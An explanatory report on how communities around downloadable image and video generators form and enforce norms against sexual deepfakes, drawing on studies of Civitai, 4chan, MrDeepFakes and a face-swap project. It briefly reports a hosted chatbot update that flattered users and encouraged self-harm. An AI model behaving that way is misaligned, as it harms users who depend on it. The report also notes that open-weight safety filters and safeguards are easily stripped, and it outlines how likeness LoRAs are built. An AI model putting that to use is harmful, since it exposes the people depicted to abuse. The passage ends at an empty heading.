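# How User Communities Around Released Generative Tools Form and Enforce Misuse Norms

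## Released generative tools and the people who gather around them

Generative tools are programs that make new images, video, sound or text after learning from many examples. Some run only on their makers' servers, and people reach them through a website or an app. Others are released, meaning that anyone can download the code or the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), run them on their own computers and change them. People who use released tools tend to find one another online, where they trade files, help beginners and argue about what the tools are for.

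Some people use released generative tools to hurt others. The best-documented harm comes from deepfakes, which are images, videos or voice recordings, made or altered by machine learning, that show a real person doing or saying something they did not. A sexual deepfake made or shared without the consent of the person it shows is a kind of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Some user communities have a misuse norm against NCII, while others exist to make it. A misuse norm is a shared expectation that an act is wrong and will bring disapproval or a sanction, such as a refusal to help, a deleted post or a ban. The kind of community a user joins matters a good deal because the maker of a released tool has few other ways to influence that user.

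### What a maker gives up on release

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) distinguishes closed models, where every request passes through the developer, from open models, which anyone who has downloaded them can run without oversight. A developer who hosts a model can monitor its use, limit the number of requests, update the safeguards, close accounts and, as a last resort, shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which proposes tiers of access to AI systems, includes all of these controls. Developers lose all of them over a copy once someone has downloaded it.

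A released tool needs no account, so its maker has no account to close when someone misuses it. The user's pictures also don't pass through a company's server, where a filter could catch them. Developers can package a filter with the model, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who has the model can trivially switch the filter off. For *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) interviewed eleven members of an open-source face-swap project. One of them said that some face-swap apps can screen out nude photographs because they process every upload centrally, and he doubted that a project without a server could do the same.

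Developers have no record of use either, because there is no central point from which they could observe what people do with downloaded weights (*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026). They can look for indirect signs, such as altered copies that people post publicly or patterns of abuse on similar hosted systems, but these don't reveal most private use.

Nobody can recall a generative tool once it is released, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Casper and colleagues compare two cases from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a model it hosted itself, then restored the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, a downloadable model that people were fetching more than three million times a month.

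The same thing happens with the altered models that users make. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, followed the links to sexual models that users of 4chan, an anonymous image board, posted in early 2026. Nearly all the links led to a single archive site. Of the models there, 63 per cent had disappeared from their original host at least once, but people could still download them.

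Hosting a tool does not always prevent misuse. In December 2025 users of the social network X got its hosted chatbot, Grok, to produce thousands of sexualised images of women and girls. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes how X then limited the chatbot to paying subscribers, though journalists found that free users could still reach the model through its website and mobile app. Still, the company was able to impose a restriction, and regulators in many countries knew whom to investigate. They may have nobody to contact about a face-swap program that an anonymous programmer posted in 2017.

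### Three generations of tools

Face-swap programs came first. An anonymous Reddit user posted the first widely available algorithm in a forum devoted to deepfakes, and many open-source projects grew out of it. These programs train on pictures of two people and then replace one face with the other, frame by frame. Making a fake took many pictures, a fair amount of technical skill and some patience, and the results were uneven. Cui and colleagues argue that, because of these demands, only a few skilled people could make convincing fakes, and they mostly targeted female celebrities, since many photographs of them were online.

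The second generation arrived with Stable Diffusion, a family of released models that make pictures from written descriptions. In their original form, these models are not very good at drawing a particular named person. Users worked around this with LoRAs (low-rank adaptations), small files that adapt a large model to a particular style, object or person.

A LoRA file is small because it stores only a compact correction to a model's weights. If one layer of the model has a 1,000 by 1,000 table of weights, ordinary further training adjusts all million numbers. LoRA training freezes that table, *W*, and learns a correction to it as the product of two thin tables, *B* (1,000 by 8) and *A* (8 by 1,000). The layer then computes with *W* + *BA*, and training adjusts only 16,000 numbers. The user saves *A* and *B* as a separate file, which does nothing without the large model but is easy to post,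 trade and combine with other files.

Hawkins and colleagues found that making a LoRA of a real person can take as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a good home computer. On the sharing site Civitai, 80 per cent of the models tagged "Celebrity" were LoRAs. A person's likeness had become a file with a name and a page, so a website's staff could find and delete it to enforce a rule.

General-purpose image-editing and video models can work from one photograph and an instruction, with no training on the person depicted. Cui and colleagues traced 66.5 per cent of the sexual videos on the 4chan board they studied to Wan, a family of released video models. Files trained on a particular person still matter for images of celebrities. SDXL, the Stable Diffusion model for which users had made the most LoRAs, accounted for 36.4 per cent of the fully synthetic images of celebrities but only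 18.2 per cent of those of other people, a gap that the researchers attributed to the supply of ready-made celebrity files. The difference between the two groups was much smaller for videos. So a ban on files of real people protects celebrities better than it protects classmates or colleagues, who can be targeted without such a file.

### Where users gather, and who is in charge

Ding and colleagues sort the technology behind AI-made NCII into eleven categories, from training data to payment companies. Users spend most of their time in only a few of these categories, each run by different people.

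The earliest well-known gathering place was r/deepfakes, a Reddit forum (or subreddit) that drew more than 90,000 subscribers before Reddit banned it in February 2018. Volunteer moderators write each subreddit's own rules and delete posts, but Reddit's staff can remove the moderators or the whole forum.

An open-source project usually spreads over several sites. The face-swap project that Widder and colleagues studied kept its code on GitHub, the largest host for software projects, and sent requests for help to its own chat server and message board, where more than 500 people were often online at once. Its leaders were its maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project and usually also run its support channels. Existing leaders chose new ones from people who had contributed code or made especially good deepfakes, inviting them into private channels and giving them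 administrative powers. Each leader then had wide discretion over whom to warn or ban. Maintainers' authority covers only their own project, because anyone who dislikes the rules can start a fork, which is a copy of the code that others develop separately under their own rules. GitHub can delete a project altogether, but one participant recalled that when it removed a program popular with music pirates, copies spread everywhere.

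Users who want finished models rather than code go to a model-sharing hub, a website where users upload, find and run models. Hugging Face is the big general-purpose hub, with more than 1.2 million models when Hawkins and colleagues counted them. Civitai, which opened in November 2022, specialises in images and lets uploaders tag their models and collect tips. Tips on celebrity models totalled roughly $1,500 across more than 34,000 models, so tips can hardly explain why people made them, and reputation or enthusiasm seems more likely.

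The owners of a hub decide what stays up, and both sites have policies on real people's likenesses. A hub can also regain some of the control given up when a model was released. Hugging Face lets users run models in its own cloud through small web applications called Spaces (Stan, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, 2026). Requests to a Space go through a server, which can carry a filter. The European non-profit AI Forensics audited image-editing Spaces in the summer of 2026 and found evidence of output moderation in only 3 per cent of them (*Unmoderated by Design*, 2026).

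4chan works differently from all of these. Users post without a lasting name, and the board that Cui and colleagues studied sets no limit on whom they may target. Over 41 days, the researchers collected 3,661 threads in which people without the skill or equipment to make NCII asked for it and a small group of "providers" made it for them. The providers created what order there was by choosing which requests to meet and sometimes opening a thread with house rules. The rules in the example that the researchers print cover how to ask and when to ask again, but don't mention consent.

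People and material move between these places. Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Resource Sharing Practices on Underground Internet Forum Synthetic Non-Consensual Intimate Image*, report that forum users exchange files, methods and finished images across several platforms, and that the more technically skilled gravitate to particular communities, including 4chan. The 4chan threads carry invitations to private Discord and Telegram groups, where outsiders see little of what goes on. Banning someone from one of these places usually doesn't cut them off from the rest.

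Sites depend on other companies to rent them servers, manage their domain names and process payments. These companies seldom judge individual posts, but they can stop doing business with a whole site. MrDeepFakes, which hosted sexual deepfakes and ran a forum for the people who made them, had more than 650,000 users when it closed in May 2025. Its operators blamed a service provider's permanent withdrawal and a loss of data. In 2025, the attorneys general of 47 American states asked Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and other payment firms to refuse sellers of tools for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

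Governments have also begun to write rules. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove NCII within 48 hours of a report. The European Union now bans AI systems that generate NCII, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

### Main dates

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | Reddit users make dozens of nude face-swap images of women celebrities | Ding and colleagues |
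| February 2018 | Reddit bans r/deepfakes | Ding and colleagues |
| November 2022 | Civitai opens | Hawkins and colleagues |
| August 2024 | Black Forest Labs releases the image model Flux | Hawkins and colleagues |
| April 2025 | Civitai prohibits content based on the likeness of real people | Ding and colleagues |
| May 2025 | MrDeepFakes closes | Ding and colleagues; Cui and colleagues |
| May 2026 | The TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal duty takes effect | Ding and colleagues |
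| July 2026 | AI Forensics publishes its audit of Hugging Face | Stan |
| 2 December 2026 | The EU ban on AI systems that generate NCII starts to apply | European Commission |

### What researchers have been able to see

Most of the research on these communities concerns NCII, partly because NCII has made up most of the known misuse. In a 2019 count cited by Widder and colleagues, it accounted for 96 per cent of deepfakes online. Another reason is probably that it is convenient to study. LoRAs named after actresses appear on public pages with download counts, and requests on 4chan appear in open threads, so researchers can count both without generating any images, as Hawkins and colleagues did.

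Public traces have gaps. Hawkins and colleagues could count only publicly downloadable models, and they warn that private communities share others. They also relied on labels chosen by uploaders, who have good reason to leave out words that would break the site's rules. Download counts also don't show how many images people made with a model.

Fame also distorts the picture of who is targeted. On the 4chan board, 55.8 per cent of the NCII that Cui and colleagues identified showed non-celebrities, compared with 4.7 per cent in earlier research. They suggest that the earlier work missed ordinary victims because each appears in only a few items, the images rarely leave the thread where they first appear, and the press takes no interest. By contrast, the 50 most targeted celebrities accounted for 38 per cent of all the celebrity material. The explanation is persuasive, but the two percentages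 do not measure change over time very well. Some of the earlier research looked at MrDeepFakes, which allowed only celebrities as targets, so part of the increase comes from studying a different site. The new figure also depends on an automated classifier that correctly distinguished celebrities from other people in 88 per cent of a 100-image test.

The evidence on communities that try to prevent misuse is thinner and of a different kind. Widder and colleagues chose their face-swap project because it had taken a public ethical stand, and their eleven interviewees, all men, were describing their own conduct. The study is useful for understanding how such people reason, but it does not show how many projects resemble theirs.

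Other misuses get less attention in this research. Hawkins, Ding, Cui and their co-authors all study sexual or other images of real people, not voice cloning. A cloned voice used in a single phone call leaves researchers much less to count. Casper and colleagues mention thousands of text models that people have retrained to disable their safeguards, but their paper covers technical protection, not the customs of those who share such models.

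Political fakes come up mostly in passing. One leader of the face-swap project discussed the likelihood that somebody had used its software to try to sway an election. The project's statement of purpose lists political commentary among the good uses of face-swapping, while its members condemn fake news. A moderator can enforce a rule against nudity by looking at the picture, but to enforce a rule against political deception, members first have to agree on whether a given video is satire or a lie. Research on sexual images may be of little help with that.

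## What makes a posted rule a working norm

Reddit, Civitai, Hugging Face and the face-swap project that Widder and colleagues studied all publish rules on misuse. A published rule may change what members do or have little effect, and its wording rarely shows which. Social scientists have fairly precise ideas about when rules change behavior, developed mostly by studying villages, fisheries and laboratory games. Only some of those ideas apply to people who run software alone at home.

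### Norms as expectations

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006). A rule is a social norm in a group if enough members know that it exists and when it applies, and prefer to follow it if they believe that enough other people follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough other people expect them to follow it (a normative expectation). Some members conform only if they also think a breach might bring a sanction.

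A norm differs from a personal conviction because a person's preference for following it depends on what others do and think. Someone who would never make a sexual deepfake of a classmate, whatever anyone else did, is acting on a conviction. Someone who refrains because nobody in the forum does it and the regulars would disapprove is following a norm, and might behave differently in another forum.

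Under Bicchieri's definition, a norm can also exist without anyone following it. Most members of a forum might be willing to follow a rule against NCII, yet break it because they believe everyone else is breaking it.

She thinks groups need norms when their members' interests conflict but everyone could gain from restraint. Her example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 4. A player who cares only about these payoffs will refuse to cooperate, because refusing gets them 4 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other player refuses. A norm follower likes mutual cooperation best, then mutual refusal, then taking advantage of a cooperator, and likes being the only cooperator least. The norm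 follower's best choice therefore depends on what they expect the other player to do.

Members of a face-swap forum might jointly gain a reputation good enough to keep its host from removing it. The comparison leaves out the person in the picture, who bears most of the harm and usually isn't a member. A forum can therefore settle on a rule that protects its members well but barely protects that person.

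### Rules, laws, licences and filters

A posted rule is a text that somebody in charge has published. The face-swap project publicly states that its software is not for changing faces without consent, but one of its developers admitted to Widder and colleagues that the project can't force users to do anything. The statement might describe a norm that members already share, help create one, or do neither.

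Laws affect people who have never heard of the community, because courts can punish those who break them. One professional deepfake maker in the same study turns down pornographic commissions by telling clients that the work may be illegal.

A licence sets the legal terms for using and copying a work, regardless of what other users think. The project's licence lets anyone run the program for any purpose, including some that the public statement condemns. Free-software advocates defend licences that permit such uses. According to Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil?* (2022), the Free Software Foundation objects even to a licence term against torture.

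A technical filter blocks an act whether or not anyone agrees. The project's leaders discussed a filter to recognise pornographic images but decided against it, partly because anyone could remove it from the code.

A norm can develop around any of these. It needs people who can form some idea of what the others do and think, but it doesn't need a written text or a court.

### Ostrom's conditions on a private computer

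The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent decades studying groups that manage fisheries, forests and irrigation canals without a government or owner doing it for them. As she recounts in *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems* (2010), she first looked for particular rules that worked everywhere, but gave up because the successful groups had very different ones. They did share a set of broader conditions. Some of these concern resources that people can use up, unlike a program, which can be copied without leaving less for anyone else. Four conditions do apply to online communities: clear membership, monitoring by members or by people answerable to them, sanctions that start low and rise with repeated breaches, and recognition by higher authorities of the group's right to make its own rules.

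*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) checked the conditions against 77 cases from published research. A case fit the theory if the group met a condition and succeeded, or did not meet it and failed. The number of cases varies by condition because many accounts did not mention every one.

| Condition | Cases that fit | In a forum or chat server | On a user's own computer |
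|---|---|---|---|
| Clear membership | 53 of 63 | Moderators can remove accounts | Anyone with a copy is a user |
| Monitoring by members or people answerable to them | 35 of 38 | Members read one another's posts | Nobody else is watching |
| Graduated sanctions | 25 of 36 | Moderators can warn, delete and ban | Moderators can only refuse future help |
| Recognition by higher authorities | 35 of 51 | The host tolerates the group's rules, or overrides them | The host has no say |

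Monitoring by members had the strongest association with success of all the conditions Cox and colleagues tested, and it is also the condition that private use removes most completely. Private use prevents graduated sanctions too, because nobody can punish a repeated breach more severely without having noticed the earlier ones. The figures are associations from studies of farming, fishing and forestry, so they don't show how much a chat server loses when it can't monitor its members. Cox and colleagues also cite critics who think sanctions are unnecessary where people have close ties, as in some Zimbabwean villages that preferred to negotiate over water. An open server whose members use joke names probably can't rely on such ties.

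Recognition usually comes from a company. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) contrasts a face-swap project that GitHub left online with other models that GitHub quickly disabled after users reported them, citing its acceptable-use policy. GitHub's tolerance applies only to what is on GitHub and gives maintainers no authority over copies on other people's machines.

Ostrom's laboratory experiments show how little information a group may need to hold its members to an agreement. Eight players divided tokens between a market with a fixed return and a shared one that paid less as the group overused it. Game theory predicted that they would put 64 tokens into the shared market, although they would have earned much more with a total of 36. Without any chance to talk, they put in even more than 64. When they could talk face to face between rounds, their earnings rose sharply, though nobody could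 enforce a promise. The players saw only the group's total after each round, but when it was too high they knew somebody had cheated, and they scolded the unknown culprit. Groups that talked and then chose to adopt fines did best, earning 90 per cent of the maximum. Users of a face-swap program don't have even the total, because nobody can count what people make at home.

Bicchieri describes how norms about private behaviour can keep public support even when people often break them in private. Her example is a norm against sex before marriage. People judge how widely others follow it from visible consequences such as teenage pregnancies, so couples who take precautions can break it without weakening anyone's belief in it. She hypothesises that such norms may last longer than others because nobody observes compliance directly, but may collapse quickly once people learn how common violations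 are.

### Four tests

Bicchieri and Ostrom between them suggest four questions to ask about any community's rule against misuse:

1. Does the community state the rule, and make clear which acts it covers? A norm can exist without being written down, but Bicchieri notes that newcomers learn unwritten prohibitions slowly and by trial and error.
2. Do members know the rule? Nobody can follow a norm, in her sense, without knowing that it exists and when it applies.
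3. Can other members see breaches? If they can't, their beliefs about how many people comply are guesses, and moderators have nothing to act on.
4. Do breaches bring a sanction? Some people need no threat, but those who do will notice when nothing happens.

An outsider can usually answer these questions from public pages, interviews or moderation records, but the answers are only indirect evidence of what members believe. A community could pass all four tests because its members agree with the rule or because they fear the moderators, and the difference would show only when the moderators stopped watching.

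### How such rules start

Online communities mostly change their rules after unexpected incidents, according to research cited in *AI Rules?* (Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues, 2025). Many moderators whom Lloyd and colleagues had interviewed earlier had dealt with troublesome AI content before writing a rule about it. A rule may therefore be a sign that members once disagreed, and communities without a rule may never have had that disagreement.

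Communities also adopt rules because of outside pressure. For *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities*, Kiene, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 40 leaders of subreddits, fan-run wikis and servers in the Fediverse, a network of independently run social media sites. The leaders adopted rules to solve problems among their members, but also to show platforms and other communities that theirs was legitimate. The face-swap project fits this pattern. One leader told Widder and colleagues that the project made public statements in response to Google dropping it from search results and GitHub putting its pages behind a login.

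Another leader of the same project instead recalled that the statement came from leaders who already agreed with one another. Both accounts could be true, since shared convictions could explain the statement's content and outside pressure could explain its timing.

The reason community leaders adopt a rule affects what they need from it. If they adopt it to reassure a host, it succeeds once the host has seen it and the public pages look clean. They then have good reason to police whatever the host can see and much less reason to ask about the rest.

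Rules imposed entirely from outside may work worse than rules members agree on themselves. Ostrom describes an experiment in Colombia in which villagers decided how much to harvest from a forest. Those given an official limit, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round, took more than those who could discuss the harvest together. The villagers knew each other far better than members of a chat server do, so the result is at most a caution for platforms that impose rules and seldom check them.

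### What subreddits have written about AI

Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues made the largest count of community rules on AI. They collected the published rules of public subreddits in July 2023 and November 2024. They refined a language model's instructions until it agreed closely with human coders, then used it to pick out the rules about AI. To measure change, they compared 227,737 English-language subreddits that appeared in both collections.

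The number of subreddits with a rule about AI rose from 1,348 to 2,808, or from 0.6 to 1.2 per cent of subreddits. Most subreddits published no rules, and among those that did, about 4 per cent had an AI rule by the end. AI rules were much more common in the biggest 1 per cent of subreddits, where 17.1 per cent had one in 2024, up from 8.4 per cent.

Of the 4,458 individual AI rules analysed from the 2024 collection, 55 per cent banned AI content outright and 18 per cent asked users to disclose it. Subreddits about celebrities made up 18 per cent of those with an AI rule but only 4 per cent of those with other rules. The reasons moderators gave were mostly about quality and authenticity. Thirteen per cent of the rules mentioned low quality and 12 per cent inauthenticity, against 3 per cent for ethics. Fewer than 5 per cent mentioned deepfakes by name, although the large share of celebrity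 subreddits might suggest concern about sexual deepfakes.

These figures describe communities that receive AI content, such as a photography forum that doesn't want synthetic images, rather than communities of people who use generative tools. The photography forum's moderators have to work out whether a machine made a picture, while in a face-swapping forum everyone knows that one did, and the difficulty is whether the person shown agreed to it. The sample probably also has too few sexual subreddits, because the researchers could collect only those on Reddit's public list. The comparison also leaves out any subreddit that Reddit closed between the two dates, which matters because closures are common in this subject.

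The count covers little beyond the first of the four tests. Lloyd and colleagues point out that a rule does not show how members behave, but they also cite evidence that a rule can influence people even without effective enforcement, by making a norm clearer. For the earlier study, *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023), Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman interviewed fifteen moderators of subreddits that restrict AI content. The moderators had limited the disruption somewhat by working with members to clarify what was acceptable, but their ways of spotting AI content were slow and inaccurate, and breaches were hard to detect even in public posts.

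### A chat server that bans the subject

A ban on discussing a use is easier to enforce than a ban on the use itself. A notice in the welcome section of the face-swap project's chat server warns that anyone who even discusses sexual content, including consensual and nonconsensual sexual deepfakes, will be banned immediately.

As a rule about what members discuss, it does well on the four tests. The notice states the rule plainly, and new members see it when they join, although some presumably don't read it. Other members can see a breach because requests for help with sexual videos appear in a channel that everyone can read. Moderators don't have to find out who is in the video or whether that person consented, because the topic is forbidden. Leaders told Widder and colleagues that they had banned people for seeking this help, often after discussing the case among themselves. The penalty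 is clear, though much harsher than Ostrom's graduated sanctions.

The project's public statement also covers making sexual deepfakes at home, and members may well know this, but the rule fails the test of visibility. A member can follow the server's rule by asking only general questions about lighting or training time, then use the answers to make a video that the project condemns. As one leader said of such users, "they're not going to tell us." Even on a well-behaved server, moderators can't tell whether members are making sexual deepfakes without mentioning them.

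Bicchieri cites an anthropologist's account of the Ik, hungry hunter-gatherers who mended their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and expect a favour in return. They left the norm of returning favours intact but avoided situations where it applied.

The ban on talk may still reduce misuse by depriving beginners of help. A server without sexual requests may also lead members to believe that hardly anyone makes such videos, which would strengthen the norm. Nobody has measured either effect. Seeing misuse would not be enough to enforce the rule. One leader sometimes learned from the program's crash logs that people were using it for pornography. He conceded that he could ban them, but he tried not to read those details because he wanted the logs for fixing the software.

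## Whose likeness may be used: consent, fame and private use

The face-swap project's chat server bans discussion of sexual deepfakes, even when the person shown has agreed to them. Other communities allow some of what the project forbids, and one has almost no limits. Someone can therefore follow every rule of their own forum while doing what members of another forum call abuse.

MrDeepFakes's rules made fame the test for whose likeness could be used. According to *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024), a person needed more than 200,000 followers on TikTok or 100,000 on Instagram, YouTube, Twitter or Twitch to count as a celebrity, but moderators did little to enforce this.

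Cui and colleagues counted 16,876 requests on the 4chan request board, where anyone can be a target, and three-quarters were for people who aren't famous. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) classed 86.1 per cent of 1,000 opening posts on the board, based on their text, as requests for synthetic sexual images of real people. Some providers reverse the MrDeepFakes rule by refusing celebrities and accepting only people from the requester's "real life". They may ask for the woman's name and how the requester knows her.

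Until May 2025, Civitai let users share models of real people but tried to stop its own image generator from making sexual pictures of them. The news site 404 Media reported in *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* that the generator had begun to refuse requests combining a celebrity's name with sexual terms. Users could also offer rewards, called bounties, for models of particular people. According to 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People*, the celebrities and influencers they requested were almost all women, and at least one bounty was for a private person. On 22 May 2025, a month after the date Ding and colleagues give for the change, Civitai announced in its *Policy Update* (2025) that it was removing every model and image of a real person, sexual or not. This included fan art of Indiana Jones, because Harrison Ford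 played him.

404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* quotes Hugging Face's content policy, which bans sexual content made without explicit consent.

| Community | Sexual images of real people | Other images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Face-swap project | Bans them, and any discussion of them, even with consent | Condemns swaps made without consent or meant to deceive; welcomes art and political commentary |
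| MrDeepFakes | Allowed adult celebrities only, and no scenes of rape, abuse or humiliation | Had a section for them |
| 4chan request board | Sets no explicit limit on targets; some providers add conditions | Not what the board is for |
| Civitai before May 2025 | Blocked them on its own generator, but users could download models of real people | Allowed them |
| Civitai since May 2025 | Bans them | Bans them |
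| Hugging Face | Requires explicit consent | Bans intentionally deceptive content |

Members of a single community may also disagree. Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues (2023), in *Studying the Online Deepfake Community*, analysed 148 discussion threads on MrDeepFakes and found a vocal group who thought it wrong to make sexual deepfakes without consent. Others defended the practice, arguing that a video isn't violence, that deepfakes are a young art form, that people have pasted faces onto other bodies for decades, that they would be happy to be deepfaked themselves, or that pornography is what viewers want.

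The appeals to precedent and demand explain why people make sexual deepfakes, but not why making them would be acceptable. The claim that a video isn't violence works as a defence only if bodily injury is the only harm that counts, and members didn't apply that standard consistently. They opposed fraud and deception whenever the subject came up, although fraud causes no bodily injury. Some objected on ethical grounds and others because they feared it would bring new laws.

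### Fame as consent

A celebrities-only rule suggests that famous people have given up the right to object. Timmerman and colleagues do not list this among the members' common justifications, and the site's operators may have had other motives, such as legal caution or the ready supply of celebrity footage. Spelled out, the idea would be:

1. People who become famous accept that strangers will look at them, talk about them and imitate them.
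2. A sexual deepfake is one more imitation of this kind.
3. Famous people have therefore already agreed to it.

It is a mistake to treat a sexual deepfake as just another imitation. An actor who agrees to appear in a film accepts that film and a good deal of gossip about it, but not every use of her face. One of the face-swap developers told Widder and colleagues that nobody may take a celebrity's likeness to sell a product. If fame doesn't permit using her face in an advertisement, it is hard to see how it permits using it in pornography. Sellers on MrDeepFakes charged an average of $87.50 a video, which weakens the defense that an advertiser profits from a celebrity while a fan only admires her. Admiration wasn't the only motive for buying a video either, since one buyer hoped it would humble a woman with a big ego.

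Fame is also a matter of degree, unlike consent to a particular use. Cui and colleagues, following Hawkins and colleagues, count an influencer with at least 10,000 followers on one platform as a celebrity. A woman with 50,000 Instagram followers is therefore a celebrity in their figures, but the MrDeepFakes rules did not permit users to target her. At 100,000 followers she would have become a permitted target without agreeing to anything.

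A face swap also uses the body of a second person, usually a sex worker who agreed to make the original film. Han and colleagues point out that these performers are harmed as well. The celebrity's fame can't stand in for the performer's consent, whatever it implies about using the celebrity's face.

The member who said that being deepfaked would be a thrill made a related mistake by substituting his or her own feelings for another person's answer. The targets had rarely been able to give one. Of the 1,942 people shown most often in the site's videos, 95.3 per cent were women.

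A more modest case for the rule is that celebrities often have more resources and support than other people, as Cui and colleagues note, so a forum that spares everyone else at least protects those least able to respond. That justifies protecting private people first, but not allowing deepfakes of actresses. Prosecutors have also acted for celebrities. *12 celebrity deepfake websites seized by Manhattan DA* (Bradbury, 2026) reports that the sites carried videos depicting some 1,200 people.

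### Images that nobody else sees

Some of the developers whom Widder and colleagues interviewed thought it permissible to make pornography of another person without consent. One of them said that people may enjoy what they like if they don't hurt anyone, and that the damage comes from posting the result, where others will see it and the person shown may find out. His reasoning has three premises:

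1. Using someone's likeness is wrong only if it hurts that person.
2. A sexual deepfake hurts the person only if other people see it or the person learns of it.
3. An image that stays on its maker's computer is never seen by others or discovered.

It follows that making one for private use is not wrong.

This is a better argument than the one from fame, and some of the research on harm fits it. Han and colleagues, summarising earlier work, list emotional and psychological trauma, damaged reputations and lost money. Widder and colleagues cite reports of anxiety, illness and lost jobs. These reports can only come from people who found out, so they don't show whether an undiscovered image does harm.

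Other evidence suggests that harm does not require exposure. Timmerman and colleagues cite a study of Wikipedia editors in which the mere possibility of appearing in fake pornography could discourage people from taking part online. A community that openly approved of private deepfakes would presumably add to that worry, even if no member ever shared a file.

It is also hard to keep an image private. Anyone who asks another person to make one shares it with the maker. A moderator on MrDeepFakes told one buyer that nothing would stop a seller from uploading the finished video elsewhere. On 4chan, requesters usually post the target's photograph in an open thread before anyone has made an image. The private-use argument therefore covers only people who make the images alone and whose files never leak, and the woman pictured bears the risk of a leak.

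A deeper objection is that people can wrong someone without hurting them. Most people would say that a man who watches his neighbour undress through a gap in her curtains has done something wrong, even if she never knows. Similarly, the MrDeepFakes members who objected to deepfakes held that it can't be right to put a person's likeness in a situation the person doesn't approve of, whatever happens to the video.

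A defender of private use can answer that sexual fantasies also involve real people who never agreed to them, and hardly anyone wants to forbid those. Unlike a fantasy, an image file can leak, but this difference is much smaller if a careful user deletes the file. A critic who still condemns him has to argue that making a realistic sexual image wrongs the person shown in a way that imagining her does not. Plenty of people believe this, and the law can reasonably act on the risk of leaks alone, but evidence about how often files leak will not settle the disagreement.

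### Fakes that are labelled as fake

Members of MrDeepFakes advised one another to put disclaimer watermarks on their videos to avoid accusations of spreading disinformation. They also shared tips on encryption and false account details. The watermarks protected the maker, but the advice also suggests an argument about the person shown, that a labelled fake harms nobody because fakes do harm by making viewers believe something untrue and a clear label prevents this.

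One face-swap developer said that hobbyists want credit for their skill, so the best deepfakes appear in a setting that draws attention to the fakery. This argument is mostly convincing for satire or film effects. If the worry about a video of a president is that voters will mistake it for a real speech, a label that viewers can see and understand removes much of that worry.

Sexual deepfakes are different because deception is not the main problem. Han and colleagues report that people who watch them often know they are fake and don't care, and that the harm to the person shown doesn't depend on how realistic the video is. The videos on MrDeepFakes, for example, were harmful even though the site's name made clear that they were fake.

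Its rules also suggest that the operators believed even an acknowledged fake could harm a celebrity. Members could not show celebrities "in a negative manner", and the examples given were scenes of rape, abuse and humiliation. This is weak evidence, though, because the operators may only have wanted to avoid trouble with the law or the press.

Labels can also be removed, since anyone can crop a watermark or repost a clip without its caption. One leader of the face-swap project thought the poor quality of most deepfakes implicitly labeled them, but Widder and colleagues observe that the project's leaders were working to improve that quality.

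### Why one project bans consensual deepfakes too

Many of the face-swap project's participants spoke of consent almost reverently. One leader said that he had no objection to pornography, but he supported the ban on helping anyone make it because he wasn't willing to work out what each user was doing. A user who wants help might be making a video of his wife, who shares his tastes, or of a neighbour's twelve-year-old daughter whom he has been filming from a distance.

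Checking consent would be a lot of work. A moderator would have to establish who is in the pictures, that the message of consent came from that person, that nobody pressured them, and that they agreed to this video and not just to being photographed. The project's moderators are volunteers dealing with strangers who use pseudonyms. Wrongly refusing help also does much less harm than wrongly giving it. A consenting couple who are turned away lose some free technical support, whereas believing a liar may help him abuse a child.

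On MrDeepFakes, one buyer asked for a deepfake of themselves and offered to provide consent. A moderator replied that no rule forbade this and that some creators would want proof of identity, which left the decision to each seller. Another buyer, who described the target as a partner, received a video after sending a few photographs. Han and colleagues warn that such informal checks let buyers pass off almost any target as a willing one.

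Civitai adopted an even broader ban for a different reason. It had defended the value of likeness models, but said it removed them to continue talks with payment companies and comply with new laws. In the same announcement, it said it was working with industry partners on standards for verifying consent, which might let some of the models return. Those standards would have to deal with the fact that a person can see what they are agreeing to when they consent to a photograph, but cannot foresee all the pictures that a LoRA of their face could produce.

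Other sites have tried to avoid investigating consent case by case. *Real Person Likeness, Deepfake, and AI-Generated Content Policy*, from the 3D-model marketplace 3DExport, requires uploaders to have written authorisation that explicitly covers commercial distribution and to produce it on request. It bans sexual deepfakes outright. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, recommended that Meta treat AI-generated sexualised impersonation as a sign that consent is missing. Moderators could then act without first proving that the person shown had refused.

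Consent is even harder to establish when the person has died. One professional told Widder and colleagues that he had made a deepfake of a dead person at the family's request and wondered whether it respected that person's wishes. 3DExport asks for authorisation from the estate where the law requires it, but the estate's permission doesn't establish what the dead person would have wanted.

### Sexual images of children

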